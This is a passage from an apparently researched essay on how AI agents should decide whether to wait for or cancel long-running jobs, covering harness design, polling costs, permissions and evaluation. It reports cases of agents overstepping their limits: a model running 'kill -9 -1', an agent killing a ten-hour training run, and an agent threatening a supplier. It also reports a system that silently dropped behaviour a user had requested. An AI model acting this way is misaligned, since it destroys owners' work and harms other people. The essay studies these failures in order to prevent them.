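If the counter shows 1.2 million of 2 million rows at minute 26, copying should finish at about minute 43, so the agent has little reason to check much sooner. If the counter hasn't moved, the chance of a hang rises to 72%, which is still too low to justify a kill that does 20 times as much harm as a needless wait. The agent might write to the owner, "The copy has added no rows for a minute, and no lock is blocking it. I'll leave it running unless you tell me to cancel." That way, the owner knows what will happen if nobody replies.

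If the counter still isn't moving at minute 60, the chance of a hang rises to 96%, just past the 95% threshold. The agent can now cancel the migration if it started it and has permission to stop it. If a clean cancellation would do only five times as much harm as a needless wait, the threshold falls to 83%, and an hour of silence is enough to justify cancelling, even without the evidence from the counter.

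The agent should cancel the operation through the database if it can, because stopping only the script that launched it may leave the database working on the last command. A database may also need as long to undo changes as it took to make them, so an agent that sends SIGTERM and then SIGKILL ten seconds later may be mistaking a slow clean-up for a failed one. The agent should look for signs of progress in the clean-up too, and judge how long to allow for it. It should force a stop only if it finds no progress, and only on the process it recorded at the start.

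Before retrying, the agent needs to confirm that the first run has ended and check what it changed. Mansoor and colleagues' results support this step. The agent can then retry once with a longer time limit. If the second run also goes silent, the input or the database is probably the cause, and the agent should let the owner decide what to do next.

The limit of one cancellation and one retry is an untested judgement. But some fixed limit is sensible, given that an agent in *Vending-Bench* kept threatening a supplier long after the goods had arrived.

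### What the harness can supply

An agent can follow this procedure only if the harness returns control to it while the job keeps running. One way to do this is to detach a command when it times out. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a system that hands the whole shell session to a background manager instead of ending it. The agent can then request a snapshot of the output or stop the job, and a notification reactivates the model when the job ends.

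The result should show that the job is still running and give the agent a way to check on it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* reports that the documentation for the open-source harness Pi describes no built-in way to stop waiting for a running tool and return an identifier for it, so developers would need an external job service or a custom tool. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends that Model Context Protocol servers without progress notifications or the protocol's experimental tasks return a job number immediately and offer a separate tool for checking on the job.

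Whether an agent is notified when a job finishes may depend on how it started the job. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code sent a notice for jobs that the main agent ran through the harness's background feature, but not for one that the agent put in the background with a shell command. An agent that expects a notice in the second case could wait for hours after the job has finished.

The harness can also show elapsed time. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that lists each background job with its status and running time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), telling negotiating agents how much time remained increased their odds of accepting an offer more than sixfold. This suggests that models can use information about time, although the task had a fixed deadline and no process to watch.

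A clock alone may not be enough, because *AgentTime* and Cheng and colleagues both describe agents that misjudge time even when they have timestamps. The harness could compare the elapsed time with the durations of healthy runs and report, for example, "Running for 25 minutes; 10% of healthy runs take longer." This seems sensible but is untested here.

Timers should count only time in which the job could have made progress. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs hundreds of agents at once to produce training data. Each job goes through setup, execution and scoring, and its timer pauses while it queues between these stages. A job with a 30-minute limit can therefore queue for 20 minutes and then work for 15, whereas an ordinary timer would stop it after 10 minutes of work.

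The timer pauses only in the queues between stages. If an agent's request waits for a busy language model during the execution stage, as happened to Metere's agents, the timer keeps running. Joshi notes that the whole allowance may also run out while a computer is asleep.

Limits on how long a command can run without output need particular care. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* allows a foreground command 60 seconds without output and 600 seconds in total, so the silent migration would reach the first limit after a minute. Its designers found that the timeout always killed development servers, which are meant to keep running. The harness now starts any command that matches one of 16 patterns in the background, but a list of patterns can't cover every slow command.

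### How often to check

Park and colleagues reproduce the instructions that two harnesses gave their models in October 2026. Claude Code tells the model not to poll background jobs, because the harness will wake it when they finish. In its repeating mode, Claude Code recommends a fallback check after at least 20 minutes, in case the job hangs or the completion notice never arrives. For work the harness can't track, such as a remote queue, it tells the model to choose a checking interval that matches how fast the work changes.

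Codex, OpenAI's harness, returns a session number if a command is still running after 10 seconds. The model can then check on the command, waiting between 5 seconds and 5 minutes each time. For sub-agents, the instructions recommend waits of minutes and warn against waiting "by reflex". When Codex pursues a long-running goal, the model may declare itself blocked only after hitting the same obstacle on three consecutive turns.

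Models don't always follow these instructions. The agent that killed a ten-hour training run in InnovatorBench had instructions to be patient. Agents also write their own waiting loops. In the logs of six developers, Yang and colleagues found 81 shell calls that the harness ended at a time limit, and 27 of these were loops waiting for a build, a test pipeline or a background job. The work may still have been running when the timeout ended the loop, and an agent could easily assume that it had stopped too.

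Every check costs money because the model has to process the whole conversation again. Providers charge much less if they processed the same text recently and still have it in a cache, which by default lasts five minutes in Claude Code. With the prices that Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, processing a conversation of 100,000 tokens costs about 2 cents from the cache and 55 cents otherwise. For a two-hour migration, that gives:

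| How the agent waits | Times the model runs | Cost of rereading the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every minute | 120 | $2.64 |
| Checks every 4.5 minutes | 27 | $0.59 |
| Checks every 5 minutes | 24 | $13.20 |
| Checks every 20 minutes | 6 | $3.30 |
| Waits for one completion notice | 1 | $0.55 |

Claude Code's instructions warn against five-minute intervals for this reason. At these prices, checking every 4.5 minutes also costs less than checking every 20 minutes, and only slightly more than a single notice. But these figures exclude the text that each check adds to the conversation, which matters more over longer waits.

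*The Agent Board* (2026) simulated waits of up to a day with one small model. An agent that kept polling used 273 tokens for a 10-minute job and 152,025 for a 24-hour job. Keeping no history between checks reduced the 24-hour total to 11,881. The paper proposes a system in which the agent leaves a note about the task and another model wakes it when the job ends. This used roughly 900 tokens whatever the job's length, which is more than polling used for the shortest job and far less than it used for the longest.

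### Limiting the damage from a wrong kill

Even a careful agent will sometimes stop the wrong process, so its permissions should limit which processes it can stop. In *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung*, Schmalbach recommends giving each run its own Unix user account and exposing as few other processes to it as possible. The agent should also lack the privilege to signal other accounts' processes. A command to kill everything would then stop little besides the agent's own processes.

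Schmalbach would also take away the agent's direct control over processes. The agent would ask a supervisor program for a restart, and the supervisor would match the request to the one job the agent owns. The supervisor could log requests, rate-limit them, or hold them for review. It could also refuse a forced kill until the job has had time to respond to SIGTERM.

Separate Unix accounts don't stop an agent from killing its own healthy migration. They also don't stop it from canceling other people's database operations if it logs in to the database as an administrator. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends guards that reject commands to instruments already in use, and a similar guard on the database could reject a second migration while the first is running.

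A harness should be just as careful when it stops jobs itself. Zhang and colleagues' system sends SIGTERM to a container, the isolated environment where an agent works, before resorting to SIGKILL. According to Joshi, when a person presses Stop, the harness should end the processes from the current turn but leave background work from earlier turns running.

*Checkpoints* are saved states from which a job can resume, so less work is lost if the agent kills a job that was still running. If the migration saves its position after every 10,000 rows, in the same transaction as the rows themselves, a new run can continue from the last complete batch. If killing a working job is then no worse than waiting needlessly for a dead one, the agent can kill a silent job after about 35 minutes instead of 110. Because each batch is committed separately, the agent can also check for progress, but other users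 may see a half-migrated table.

Saving too often wastes time as well. If each save takes C minutes and interruptions come every M minutes on average, saving every t minutes costs about C ÷ t in saves and t ÷ 2M in lost work, per minute of running. The total is lowest when

t = √(2CM).

If a training run takes one minute to save and is interrupted every ten hours, the best interval between saves is about 35 minutes. Killing the run then loses about 17 minutes of work on average, instead of everything since the start.

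A supervisor that restarts failed programs needs to wait longer between attempts when restarting doesn't help. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write small programs that run for months, for example to watch a camera. If one crashes, the supervisor restarts only that program, with its saved state. If it keeps crashing, the supervisor waits longer between restarts, up to an hour. The supervisor never stops trying, because outages usually end and a program it gave up on would stay down until somebody noticed.

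That is reasonable for a camera, but a migration that isn't idempotent shouldn't restart 24 times a day. Wactorz makes one exception. If a program's code doesn't compile, the Wactorz monitor reports the problem to the user instead of restarting the program.

A successful restart also doesn't prove that the job is doing what its owner wanted. In the Wactorz demonstration, a user asked for a counter that would divide by zero when it reached ten. The system repaired the crash by removing the division, so the counter kept running but no longer did what the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge this and report no systematic measurements of how often repairs succeed.

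### When waiting is the mistake

Waiting for a hung job ties up machines as well as money. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, cancelling jobs whose results were no longer needed raised output by 23%, from 0.30 to 0.37 tasks a second. This is a good reason to cancel promptly when the jobs are replaceable and the system knows it doesn't need them, but it doesn't apply to an agent watching the only copy of a migration.

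AWS's *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows* advises developers to detect and end unexpectedly long runs, and rates the risk of not doing so as high. This still leaves time for slow processes, because the guidance says a limit should cover the longest acceptable run, including slow starts, and suggests rounding it up. It also recommends progress events and a graceful way to stop. Such a limit works best as a fallback for when the agent fails to act.

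A stronger objection is that a hung migration may do harm while the agent waits. Suppose it holds a lock that prevents customers from placing orders. If waiting on a hung job is as harmful as killing a working one, the threshold for cancelling falls from 95% to 50%. The row counter hasn't moved by minute 25, which puts the chance of a hang at 72%, so the agent is justified in cancelling 35 minutes earlier than originally planned. The agent should therefore find out who is waiting for the job as well as whether it is making progress.

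In some emergencies, it doesn't matter whether the process has hung. A script that is deleting the wrong records hasn't hung, but it does more damage the longer it runs. The agent should stop it at once, or freeze it with SIGSTOP if that is enough. The owner can make this easier by agreeing beforehand on when to make an emergency stop, such as at the first deletion outside a named table.

Even a fast agent is the wrong safeguard when people could be hurt or equipment damaged. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* says developers should build physical safety limits into the tools or the equipment's own control software, and an operator must be able to override the agent immediately. A fixed rule can stop a motor without waiting for a model to reply.

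### An evaluation that would measure premature kills

To measure premature kills, researchers need to know whether each killed job would have finished. They can know this if they write the jobs themselves and decide in advance which ones will hang. In their tests of harnesses, Yang and colleagues used a program suited to this, which logged its start, a heartbeat every two seconds, any signals it received and its normal end, independently of what the agent reported.

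The evaluation could use pairs of jobs with the same command and early output, where one is slow and the other hangs. Some slow jobs should stop adding rows for several minutes, as a real migration does while it builds an index. Otherwise an agent could pass by reading the row counter twice. Each agent would also see records of earlier runs, with hang rates of 0.5%, 5% or 20% in different versions, to test whether it waits longer when hangs are rare.

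Researchers could test equal numbers of slow and hung jobs in each version and then calculate the results for the hang rate shown in the records. Suppose an agent kills 4% of slow jobs and 90% of hung ones in every version:

| Share of jobs that hang | Wrong kills per 1,000 jobs | Correct kills per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 40 | 4 or 5 |
| 5% | 38 | 45 |
| 20% | 32 | 180 |

About nine in ten of the same agent's kills would be wrong on a reliable system, compared with about one in seven on an unreliable one. A single percentage without the hang rate would therefore be little help in predicting how the agent would do in practice.

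An agent that never kills anything would have no premature kills, so the score must also include how long it takes to deal with a hang. Maldaner and colleagues report success, cost and reaction time together for a similar reason. A fixed 60-minute timeout would be a useful baseline. It kills 1% of healthy migrations and needs no language model, so an agent that inspects processes should be able to do better.

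The log should record what sent each signal, so that researchers don't attribute the harness's kills to the model. Running each model in several harnesses would further separate the model's effects from the harness's. The machine should also run another user's job with a similar name, to reveal scope errors such as killing that job.

Measuring how often an agent makes a rare mistake takes many runs. If an agent kills none of 300 healthy jobs, researchers can be about 95% confident that its true rate of killing healthy jobs is below 1%, provided the runs are independent. Repeated runs of one task may not be independent, so the 300 should cover many different tasks.

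An existing benchmark shows how much time this could take. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested agents with delayed and silently dropped replies. Its 1,350 runs took about 58 hours, or less than three minutes each on average. The benchmark counts a run as a system failure if the run hits a time or step limit or an error stops it, but this measure doesn't show whether an agent gave up on a tool that was only slow.

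If each run included an hour's wait, 1,350 runs would take 1,350 hours of machine time. A simulated clock would greatly reduce this, but agents might notice that it disagrees with other clocks on the machine, or behave differently when waiting takes no real time. Researchers could repeat a small sample in real time to check whether the kill rates match.
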